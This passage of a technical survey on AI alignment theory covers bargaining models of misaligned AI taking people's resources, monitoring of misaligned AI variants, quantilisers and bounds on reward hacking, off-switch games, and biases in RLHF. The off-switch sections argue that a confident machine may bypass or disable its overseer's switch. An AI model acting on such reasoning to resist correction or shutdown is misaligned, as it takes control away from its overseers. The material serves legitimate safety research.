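Herrmann and colleagues also consider the machine's reach, meaning the problems it can take on. In one of their examples, Alice can open any of three boxes, whose random payoffs average 2, 0 and −1.67, or leave them shut and get nothing. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but he can also open two boxes worth 2.5 and 5. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 on her own and Bob averages 1.9. Alice would still gain by delegating to Bob if he kept a fee below 1.23, although his interests would then differ from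 hers. Greater reach can also do harm if the new options include much worse ones, as it did when the clinic's program became able to send patients home untreated.

### Bargaining over resources

In the dosing example, people could always take the decision back and lose no more than 0.083. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers a future in which they may not have that fallback. The paper argues against the hope that people and AI will remain mutually beneficial partners whatever the AI's objective is.

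People and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's capability, k, is how much it produces towards its own goal per unit of resources. Its objective gives weight a to people's payoff and 1 − a to its own output, so a is the degree of alignment. People's payoff from a share z of the resources is 1 − e^(−sz), where s is how productively people use resources. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff, B, was 1 − 1/e, or 0.632. AI raises s, so people can be as well off as before with a smaller share, x = 1/s. If their productivity doubles, x is 0.5.

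Mohseni predicts the division with Nash's bargaining solution, a standard formula that gives each side at least what it would have without an agreement. The formula can apply without formal negotiations, as long as each side's actions affect the other and each could stop cooperating. Without an agreement, people can end up with less than B, because the AI might outbid them for land, energy and materials. They could therefore accept a peaceful agreement and still be worse off than before AI, which is a positive status-quo loss.

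### While the AI still needs people

An AI that gives people no weight (a = 0) may still leave them resources if it depends on their labour, institutions or infrastructure. Mohseni defines the AI's independence as the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without them.

An AI with capability k and an independence of 0.3 produces 0.3k if it takes all the resources and gets no human help. If it leaves people a share z that is large enough to keep them contributing, it produces k(1 − z), so it gains from such an agreement when z is less than 70%. People need 50% to be as well off as before, so both sides gain if people get between 50% and 70%. At an independence of 0.6, the AI gains only if people get less than 40%, which is too little to restore their earlier payoff. Greater capability alone doesn't change these limits, because it multiplies the AI's output by the same factor with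 or without an agreement.

People may not gain from an agreement with an AI even when both sides could. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, it gives people only what they would get without an agreement or what keeps them contributing, whichever is worth more to them. Suppose they would lose half of B, what they had before, without an agreement, and keeping them at work takes less than the remaining half. They then end up with half of B. Competition between AIs for human partners would raise people's share, but never above 1 minus the AI's independence, a limit that goes to zero as AIs stop needing people.

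People could also threaten to impose losses on the AI. A fully independent AI that places no weight on their payoff will leave them better off than before only if those losses exceed a fraction x of what it can produce. When x is 0.5, a threat to destroy 8 units of output is enough at k = 10, where it amounts to 80% of production, but not at k = 100, where it amounts to only 8%.

### The weight that a fully independent AI needs

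When the AI no longer needs people and they cannot threaten it, only the weight a can keep them above B. Mohseni's lower bound on a follows from comparing two outcomes:

1. If the AI has all the resources, its objective is worth (1 − a)k.
2. If it leaves people the share x, its own output falls by kx, which costs (1 − a)kx. People's payoff rises from 0 to B, which adds aB.
3. The AI therefore gains from leaving them x only if aB is greater than (1 − a)kx, or a > kx/(kx + B).
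4. A larger share doesn't lower the requirement. People have diminishing returns, so each further unit adds less to their payoff while costing the AI as much as before.

The bound holds however the two sides bargain, as long as both must end up better off than they would be without each other. Mohseni also derives the exact threshold for an AI with all the bargaining power, which is k/(k + s/e). Such an AI keeps giving people resources only while giving the next unit adds more to its objective than it takes away, so the threshold depends on how much people gain from the last unit they need. The table uses x = 0.5 and B = 0.632.

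| Capability k | Lower bound on a | Weight on people's payoff relative to the AI's own output | Exact threshold with full bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 7.9 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 79 | 0.99 |

The third column shows the lower bound as a ratio, a/(1 − a). Each tenfold rise in capability requires a tenfold rise in this ratio, although a itself barely changes once it is close to 1.

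These numbers depend on the units. If we measure people's payoff on a scale with ten times as many points, B becomes 6.32, and the lower bound at k = 10 falls from 0.89 to 0.44 without any change in behaviour. So a statement like "the AI is 90% aligned" is meaningless here until someone fixes both units. But in any fixed units, the threshold approaches 1 as k grows and x stays the same.

The AI may also have learned to value a measurable proxy for people's payoff. In Mohseni's version, a fraction f of the proxy is people's actual payoff and the rest is a constant, so the effective weight is af/(1 − a + af). At f = 0.5, a nominal weight of a = 0.9 gives an effective weight of only 0.82, which is below the lower bound at k = 10. This proxy is mild because, unlike many of those in earlier sections, it never rewards the AI for making people worse off.

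### Do the AI's goals ever run out?

The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. The premise is that, as capability grows, the value of one more unit of resources to the AI rises without limit relative to its value to people who have just enough to match their earlier payoff.

Mohseni tested how much this premise matters by calculating the required weight for 16,384 combinations of parameters, with capabilities from 1 to 10,000. The required weight was between 0.9 and 0.9999 in 42% of the combinations when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and in none when it didn't. For AIs that were highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could greatly harm people if talks failed, the median required weight was 0.98 with the premise and 0.51 without it. These shares reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and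 are not probabilities.

The premise also fails if human productivity grows as fast as the AI's. If s always equals k, then k cancels from the exact threshold, which stays at 1/(1 + 1/e), or 0.73, because people's needs shrink as fast as the AI's use for resources expands. If s is always a tenth of k, the threshold is also constant but higher, at 0.96.

Mohseni supports part of the premise with arguments for instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and power are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies to such arguments in general. He argues that the claim that many agents would pursue power even at catastrophic cost to people is much stronger than the claim that power would help them reach their goals. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.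 In Mohseni's terms, such an agent has a larger *a*, or a goal whose value levels off. The objection does not affect the theorem, but it undermines the inference from the usefulness of resources to the parameter values that make the threshold approach 1.

Some alignment may be necessary even if goals are satiable. Suppose people value being able to correct the AI, and no gain in consumption would make up for losing that ability. An AI with all the bargaining power will leave them better off than before only if its weight a is at least rg/(rg + c). Here r is the chance that people use full control to correct the AI, g is the value of the AI's goal between 0 and 1, and c is the weight people put on control. With r = 0.5, g = 1 and c = 0.1, a must be at least 0.83 at any level of capability. Better oversight raises r and therefore the required weight, because the AI has more to lose by accepting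 correction.

### Objections to the bargaining model

Mitochondria and farm animals are apparent counterexamples, since they have long lived with far more powerful partners. Mohseni replies that such partnerships survive either because the stronger side controls the weaker side's reproduction or because it still needs the weaker side. That need can end. One single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their work, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell steeply once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. If people survived because machines controlled their reproduction, they would be in the position of domesticated animals.

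Another objection is that a rich enough economy could support everyone with a tiny fraction of its resources. Mohseni agrees that growth lowers the required weight, as in the case where it stays at 0.73. But a fully independent AI (a = 0) would lose output by giving up even that fraction, so it has no reason to do so unless people can penalize it. Whether growth is enough for other AIs depends on how far technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy.

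An AI that doesn't need people might also leave them alone. The partnership then ends, but Mohseni accepts that people keep their earlier payoff, since they lose nothing if bargaining fails. This limits the harm the model can predict, because people never get less than they would without an agreement. Their status-quo loss is therefore at most the part of B that they would lose if bargaining failed. If that part is 10%, they lose no more than 10%, however capable the AI is and whatever its objective. Large losses require assuming that the AI can and would take most of what people have, and Mohseni assumes that its ability to do this grows with its capability.

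Laws do not remove the need for alignment. Property and contract rights protect people only while the AI gains more from continued trade than from breaking the rules, and the gains from trade disappear as it stops needing people. After that, laws would need an enforcer to bind it. If the enforcer is another AI, it matters how much weight that AI gives to people's payoff. If the enforcer is a constraint inside the AI, that constraint is itself a form of alignment. If AI instead remains a tool, the question becomes how much weight the people who control it give to everyone else.

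### Can the required alignment last?

A population of AIs may become less aligned over time. Mohseni supposes that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, so an aligned variant that leaves people half of its resources grows more slowly than one that leaves them nothing. Misaligned variants spread unless monitors remove, on average, at least as large a share of their resources as aligned variants leave to people. If monitors detect 60% of misaligned variants and remove 80% of the resources of those they detect, the average loss across all misaligned variants is 48%, slightly less than the 50% needed.

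If the monitors come from the population they monitor, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. Suppose the monitors would catch 80% of misaligned variants if all the monitors were aligned, and would take everything from the ones they catch. Aligned variants then win if misaligned ones make up less than 37.5% of the population, and lose if they make up more.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe how selection can favour alignment. AI systems that share software and infrastructure can fail together, and people may be more willing to restore those that have helped them. Helping people therefore slows an AI lineage's growth in normal times but improves its chances after a shared failure. This advantage depends on people identifying the helpful systems accurately, and it disappears once AIs can restore themselves well enough. In both papers,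 AIs' growing independence removes the reason to benefit people. Lo and Zhao add that selection may favour too little helpful behaviour for people to survive.

### Why the two models disagree

Delegation theory keeps the bias fixed as capability grows, while Mohseni keeps the weight fixed. These are different assumptions, and a change to the dosing program shows how they are related. Let its objective give weight a to patients, measured by minus the squared dosing error, and weight 1 − a to drug sales, with each unit of the drug adding k to sales. Raising the dose by a small amount adds (1 − a)k per unit to the objective and subtracts 2a times the overdose. The program stops where these are equal, so its bias is

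b = (1 − a)k/(2a).

With a weight of 0.9, the bias is 0.06 at k = 1 and 0.56 at k = 10. The part of the program's objective that concerns patients hasn't changed, but the other part is ten times as strong.

A fully informed program without a cap is worth using if this bias is below 0.289, which requires a > k/(k + 0.577), or a above 0.63, 0.95 and 0.99 at k = 1, 10 and 100. This formula has the same form as Mohseni's exact threshold, although this model involves no bargaining. To keep the bias at 0.2, as delegation theory assumes, designers would have to raise a from 0.71 at k = 1 to 0.96 at k = 10 and 0.996 at k = 100. So if k grows and the weights keep the same meaning, assuming a constant bias already means assuming that alignment keeps improving.

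Capability also means different things in different models. Information about the right dose helps the program serve patients, while higher output per unit means the program gives up more by holding back. A real machine may improve in both ways at once. In the dosing example, perfect information saves people at most 0.083, but the loss from bias grows with the square of k when the weight is fixed. The loss from higher productivity therefore eventually exceeds any gain from information, unless people limit the doses or stop using the program.

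In delegation theory, people can do either of those things, so they can keep a very biased program from making them worse off than if they had decided for themselves. In Mohseni's model, people may lose part of what they had by refusing to cooperate, and the loss grows as the AI becomes more capable.

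## Which limits on optimisation come with a proved bound on loss?

People can cap the doses a biased program may give if they know which doses are dangerous. Often nobody can list the dangerous actions in advance, but people have a reference policy whose risks they already accept, such as what trained staff do now. A designer can then limit how far the machine departs from that policy. The Goldilocks theorem shows that some gentle limit of this kind helps, but it doesn't identify which one. The guarantee for early stopping requires an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Other limits come with bounds on loss that a designer can calculate from different information.

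### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the paper. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action the reference policy ever takes.

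Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), never negative, that the proxy leaves out. The bound on this cost takes three steps:

1. The reference policy takes action a with probability D(a). The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantiliser takes each of them with a probability of D(a)/q and never takes any other.
2. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy.
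3. The expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, so it is at most 1/q times the reference policy's expected cost.

If the staff's actions have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance. This holds however bad the proxy is. The worst case occurs when the proxy ranks every disastrous action in the top 0.1%.

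Limiting optimisation to bound the loss also lowers performance. Suppose the reference policy's proxy scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its average hidden cost is 0.01. True utility is the proxy score minus the hidden cost.

| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average cost | Guaranteed average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
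| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 2.6% | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best when q is about 2.6%. A smaller q might still make people better off, but nobody could guarantee it. A designer who overestimates the reference cost will choose too large a q and lose some of the benefit.

No other rule offers a better trade-off than the quantiliser under these assumptions. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy, all the hidden harm might come from that action, and the bound would fail. Among rules within this limit, the quantiliser has the highest average proxy score because it makes the top-ranked actions 1/q times as likely. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof of this and adds that a rule that sometimes takes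 actions the reference policy never takes can do unlimited harm.

An online discussion, *Explained simply quantilizers*, suggests best-of-n selection as a simpler method that is almost as good. The chance that a given action appears among n draws is at most n times D(a), so best-of-1,000 multiplies the expected cost by at most 1,000, the same bound as for a quantiliser with q = 0.001. Its choice is on average 0.1% from the top of the proxy's ranking, compared with 0.05% for the quantiliser.

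### Where the quantiliser's guarantee fails

The proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so the proxy may overrate actions but not underrate them. Suppose a proxy overrates its top 10% of actions by 9 and underrates all others by 1. Its average error under the reference policy is zero, yet the true value of a quantiliser with q = 0.1 is 9 below its proxy score. Carey shows that if the proxy can underrate actions by any amount but overrate them only by a bounded amount, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantiliser. If both kinds of error can be arbitrarily large, only imitation has any guarantee.

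Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In all three, they achieved more true reward than machines trained to maximise the proxy. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, where a one-legged robot had to hop forwards and the proxy rewarded leaning. In a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilisers learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem.

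MIRI notes that quantilisers also behave poorly when choices repeat. Suppose staff take a risky shortcut on 10% of days, independently, and disaster follows only after six such days in a row. Over any six days, the reference risk is one in a million. If the proxy ranks the shortcut highest, a quantiliser that chooses afresh each day with q = 0.1 takes it every day, and disaster is certain. Each day's choice stays within the factor-of-10 bound, but over six days the factors multiply to a million.

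Choosing among whole six-day plans restores the original bound, which limits the risk to one in 100,000, but it weakens the optimisation. If daily proxy scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, choosing from the top 10% every day adds 10.5 to the six-day total, while choosing from the top 10% of plans adds only 4.3.

### Proxies that correlate with true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a bound that, unlike the quantiliser's, depends on how good the proxy is. They measure this by the proxy's correlation r with true reward across the states and actions that occur under the reference policy. A proxy can have a high r and still be badly wrong about situations that rarely or never arise under that policy.

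In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. People want short journeys, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys when everyone drives normally. A machine that maximises average speed makes its cars block the motorway's entry ramp, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking because the true reward is lower than under the reference policy. In the terms used here, the status-quo loss is positive, with the reference policy as the status quo.

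Their bound uses the chi-squared divergence in place of KL divergence. Let Q(x) be the share of time the reference policy spends on each combination x of state and action, with later steps discounted, and let P(x) be the share for the new policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x). The proof then goes as follows:

1. Standardise both rewards by subtracting their averages under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviations there.
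2. Write the standardised proxy as r times the standardised true reward plus a remainder W. Under the reference policy, W has an average of zero, a variance of 1 − r² and no correlation with true reward.
3. Under the new policy, the average of W is the sum of (P(x) − Q(x)) × W(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ².
4. The proxy's gain is r times the true gain plus the average of W, so

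true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

Both gains are in standard deviations. The subtracted term is the most that the proxy's errors could have contributed, so any larger proxy gain must partly reflect a true gain. Splitting the true reward into r times the proxy plus a remainder gives another lower bound on the true gain, r × proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²). This second bound is weaker whenever the first is positive, but it can be tighter when both allow a loss.

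A quantiliser's chi-squared divergence is exactly 1/q − 1, so the bound also applies to quantilisers, and hidden costs no longer have to be non-negative. The next table again uses normally distributed proxy scores.

| Fraction q | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain if r = 0.9 | Correlation needed to guarantee a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
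| 10% | 9 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 99 | 2.67 | −1.86 | 0.96 |

Stronger selection on the proxy requires a closer match between the proxy and true reward to keep the same guarantee. The guarantee is conservative because it holds for any relationship between the proxy's errors and true reward. If the proxy and true reward were jointly normal, choosing from the top 1% by proxy score would raise true reward by 2.4.

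The bound may also fail to guarantee any gain. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves on the reference policy in both proxy and true reward, yet the bound is never positive. The right-hand side is zero for the reference policy, so a designer who maximises it will at worst keep that policy. The designer still has to estimate r, for instance from a sample of situations that people have scored.

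### Why a limit on KL divergence is weaker

The error can be large even when the KL divergence is small, as it was with heavy-tailed proxy scores. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, and the remainder W is 1,000 for that action and almost zero elsewhere. W then has a standard deviation of about 1, so raising the action's probability to 1% raises the average of W by 10 standard deviations. The KL divergence is only 0.08, while the square root of the chi-squared divergence is 10, equal to the error. Chi-squared divergence is so much larger because it depends on the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, whereas KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio.

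Both belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, in which higher orders penalise large ratios more. KL divergence is order 1, and the order-2 divergence used by Zhang and colleagues equals ln(1 + χ²). At infinite order, only the largest ratio counts. The online essay *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* points out that a machine with an infinite-order penalty is a quantiliser.

The choice of distributions to compare also matters. The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions in a given situation, but in longer tasks, slight changes in each action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum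 change in true reward. Their limit therefore covers the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions.

They tested both kinds of limit in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty at the strength that worked best. Results for traffic and insulin are in thousands, and higher is better in every setting.

| | Traffic | Pandemic rules | Insulin | Language model | Watering tomatoes |
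|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² limit on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a limit, optimising the proxy left true reward below the reference level in every setting. The chi-squared limit raised it above that level in every setting and achieved most of the possible gain for insulin, but little of it for the pandemic rules. In the pandemic simulation, a KL limit on the states visited did even better, at −10.24, so the choice of what to compare can matter more than the choice of divergence. For the language model, where a larger reward model stood in for true reward, the two limits differed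 little. All these figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who can't observe true reward can't choose it that way.

### Machines that are uncertain about the objective

Another approach gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both aim to maximise the person's true utility, but the machine is uncertain what that utility is and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small game of this kind to study when a machine would leave its off switch enabled. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off.

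Suppose the clinic's scheduling program is evaluating whether to move all appointments to the evening. It assigns a 70% probability to the change being worth 10 to people and a 30% probability to it being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

- If the program acts at once, the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- If it waits and the overseer judges correctly, people get 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, so the expected utility is 7.

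In general, suppose a machine waits for a rational overseer to decide on an action worth U. The overseer allows it when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so people get the larger of U and 0. This is never less than U or 0, so waiting does at least as well on average as acting without waiting or switching off. It does strictly better than both if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. With such an overseer, a machine that waits never leaves people worse off than if it were off.

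The incentive to wait disappears if the machine is certain of the change's value. A machine that is sure the change is worth 10 has nothing to learn from the overseer and gains by bypassing one who might wrongly refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for such a machine only if the overseer is perfectly rational.

Even an uncertain machine will stop deferring if its estimate of the overseer's error rate is high enough. Let G be the action's expected benefit, counting only the good cases, and L its expected harm, counting only the bad ones. If G exceeds L and the overseer errs with probability e whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth G − e(G + L) and acting is worth G − L, so the machine waits only when e is below L/(G + L). In the clinic, G is 7 and L is 6, so the program defers at error rates up to 46%. With 99% confidence that the change was good,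 the limit would be about 2%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a less harmful kind of error, which the overseer makes mostly when little is at stake, and find the same tension between the machine's uncertainty and the overseer's reliability. Sometimes the machine should not defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

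Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to defer but made it less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from. The model assumes that the overseer's decision is the machine's only source of information about people's values. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and decide for itself.

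### Does uncertainty guarantee deference?

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the theorem relies on assumptions that real machines may not meet. The theorem resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may reasonably avoid information because the information could mislead it, and designers might want that kind of caution. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general. Neth shows that an agent that sees any chance, however slight, of updating wrongly will sometimes do better by refusing free information.

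Neth's other objection is that even an ideal reasoner may not defer to a person whose answers can be wrong. Suppose an assistant is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, whose utility from it could be anything between −10 and 90 with equal probability. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. But Alice might lie or deceive herself, or the assistant might mishear her. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better. For any error rate above zero, an assistant that is confident enough in its choice doesn't defer.

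This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because deferring means obeying the answer as well as hearing it. At an error rate of 2%, obeying Alice is worth about 39.7. An assistant that could hear her answer and then choose for itself would get 40, by booking regardless of what she said.

Neth considers the reply that a machine should sometimes overrule a person who is probably mistaken. If the machine's confidence is justified, it does people little harm by not asking. In the hotel example, the assistant's guess gives up at most 0.5 out of 40.5. Neth answers that the confidence depends on the machine's prior beliefs about human values, and specifying those beliefs may be as hard as specifying the values. Suppose the program in the clinic example is 99% confident in its proposals, but 30% of them are harmful and the overseer errs 3% of the time. The program acts without asking, and people get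 1 per proposal on average, when deferring would have given them 6.6.

Neth also argues that there is no good reason to assume that failures to defer are very rare, because misleading signals about preferences are common, and that even one failure could be irreversible. The incentive in the off-switch theorem is still real, but its size depends on the machine's beliefs, which people would have to get right in advance.

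### Repairing the proxy with human preferences

If people can judge whole courses of action, a designer can use their comparisons to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a hand-written proxy and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, the machine optimises the corrected proxy, and people compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The correction stays close to zero where the original proxy matched people's comparisons. Elsewhere, the method is biased towards lowering the score of the worse behaviour, because most harmful proxies overrate something.

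The paper proves a bound on total ideal loss over T rounds for one version of the method. This bound grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound on average loss per round falls towards zero as T increases. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on the average is about a tenth as large. The proof assumes that true return is a weighted sum of known features and that people are more likely to prefer the better of two courses of action when the difference in return is larger.

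However, the constants in the bound can be very large. One factor measures how little can be learned from people's answers when one option is much better than the other, because people almost always choose the better option whether the gap is large or very large. This factor is about 22,000 if returns can be as high as 10, on the scale where a difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the better option. The bound therefore describes how fast the loss eventually shrinks, but may be too loose to be useful for the first few hundred comparisons.

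This version also has to search for the pair of policies whose comparison would be most informative, which is intractable in complex environments. The experiments used a simpler version without that search, so the √T bound doesn't cover it. The simpler version has only the guarantee mentioned earlier, relative to the reference policy. That guarantee applies once the machine's behaviour stops changing between rounds and requires, among other things, that people's comparisons contain no errors.

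The experiments covered traffic, pandemic rules, insulin and the tomato task, and used simulated preferences in place of human ones. The repaired proxies led to policies that outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks and matched or beat every rival method by the end. This held even in the insulin task, where the original proxy underrated good treatment because of its cost. But when the machine optimised the repaired insulin proxy for longer than it had during the repair, true reward eventually fell.

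## What if people disagree, or their values fit no single utility function?

So far we have assumed that everyone shares one true utility function, U. If a clinic's patients want different things, each has their own U, and a schedule that helps some of them may harm others.

### Conflict across a population

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measures disagreement within a population of humans and machines, whereas the norm-based degree rates a set of rules. Each member of the population holds at most one goal in a given problem area. The population's misalignment in that area is the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals.

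Suppose six patients want long visits, three want short waits, a scheduling program aims to see as many patients as possible, and any two different goals are incompatible. The nine patients and the program form 45 pairs, of which 6×3 + 6×1 + 3×1 = 27 conflict, so misalignment is 27/45 = 0.6. Most of these conflicts are between patients, so giving the program the majority's goal would lower misalignment only to 21/45, or 0.47.

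A fuller version allows for partial conflict between goals and gives more weight to pairs who both care about the area. Kierans and colleagues apply this version to a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation program. Misalignment is 0.09 for groceries, where the program saves the shopper time, and 0.42 for household goods, where it encourages impulse purchases.

The score does not measure loss, because it leaves out whether anyone's actions turn out well and who has power over whom. If a tenth patient with the same goal replaced the program, the score would still be 0.6, even though that patient couldn't rebook anyone's visit.

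LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system is only ever aligned relative to particular people. Suppose one person values two outcomes at 0.8 and 0.2, and another values them at 0.2 and 0.8. Any proxy is off by at least 0.3 for one of them, even after adding the constant that fits that person best. The uniform bound therefore cannot guarantee both people an ideal loss (the shortfall from their best outcome) below 0.6. Whichever outcome the machine picks, one of them loses 0.6.

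LaCroix also proposes, explicitly not as a theorem, that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, are used in more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it has a precise target and few people have a direct stake in it. On this view, a larger action set can raise human loss because the system then affects people whose values conflict.

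### When a mild majority outvotes a strong minority

Averaging everyone's utility gives a single U again. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how well language models serve this average when developers train them on people's choices between pairs of replies. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, given unlimited data, of the best attainable average utility to the average utility under the trained policy. With a distortion of 2, people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

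In this model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). Choices follow utility more reliably as β increases. At β = 4.6, a person prefers the best possible reply to the worst with probability 0.99.

Suppose an AI assistant can either describe every chart in words or leave the descriptions out. A quarter of its users rely on screen readers and need the descriptions, while the rest find them slightly annoying.

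| | Share of users | Utility with descriptions | Utility without | Chance of choosing descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-reader users | 25% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Other users | 75% | 0 | 0.2 | 29% |
| *All users* | 100% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 46% |

Replies without descriptions win 54% of comparisons, so a policy trained to win comparisons leaves the descriptions out. This gives an average utility of 0.15, while including them would give 0.25, or 1.67 times as much. The minority's preference is five times as strong as the majority's, but it shifts the chance of choosing descriptions only about 2.3 times as far from an even split (49 percentage points, compared with 21).

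The average loss also doesn't show who loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) breaks the loss down by person. Here each screen-reader user loses 1 and every other user gains 0.2, so the average loss is 0.1.

Distortion, like any share of the best attainable utility, depends on where zero falls on the utility scale. Adding 1 to every utility would reduce the ratio here from 1.67 to 1.09.

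### Three training methods compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one reward model to all the comparisons, as if a single person had made them. It then trains the policy to maximise that reward while staying close to a reference policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model but is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons.

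Gölz and colleagues express their results in terms of

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.34 at β = 4.6 and close to β/2 when β is large.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on departure from the reference policy | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | More than D, at most D²; at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β, or without bound if the two replies in a pair are not drawn independently |
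| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |

D is the ratio of two slopes. Near indifference, the probability of choosing an option rises by β/4 per unit of utility, or 1.15 at β = 4.6. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, it rises by an average of 0.49 per unit, which makes D 2.34. To prove that no method can do better, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who value one option at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values that option at 0 and the others at some tiny amount. With the right group sizes, every pair of options splits the choices evenly, so the data can't show which option the minority values, however many people answer. More consistent choices make this worse, because they show which option someone prefers but not how strongly.

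The proof for Nash learning uses the same slopes. The policy Nash learning produces wins at least half of its comparisons with the best permitted policy, and the slopes then limit how much better the best permitted policy can be.

RLHF can do much worse if most comparisons involve replies that the policy will rarely give. Suppose 96% of users value replies a, b and c at 0.22, 0 and 1, and the other 4% value them at 0, 1 and 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, but the reference policy almost never gives it, and the KL limit keeps it rare. That leaves a, worth 0.21 on average, and b, worth 0.04. Users would prefer a to b 70% of the time, but hardly anyone compares them directly. Against c, b wins 4.9% of comparisons and a wins 4.6%, so RLHF ranks b higher and users get about a fifth of the value they would get from a. Nash learning would choose a. In a similar example with β = 10, the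 ratio of the best achievable average value to the value achieved is about 500 for RLHF and at most 5 for Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself.

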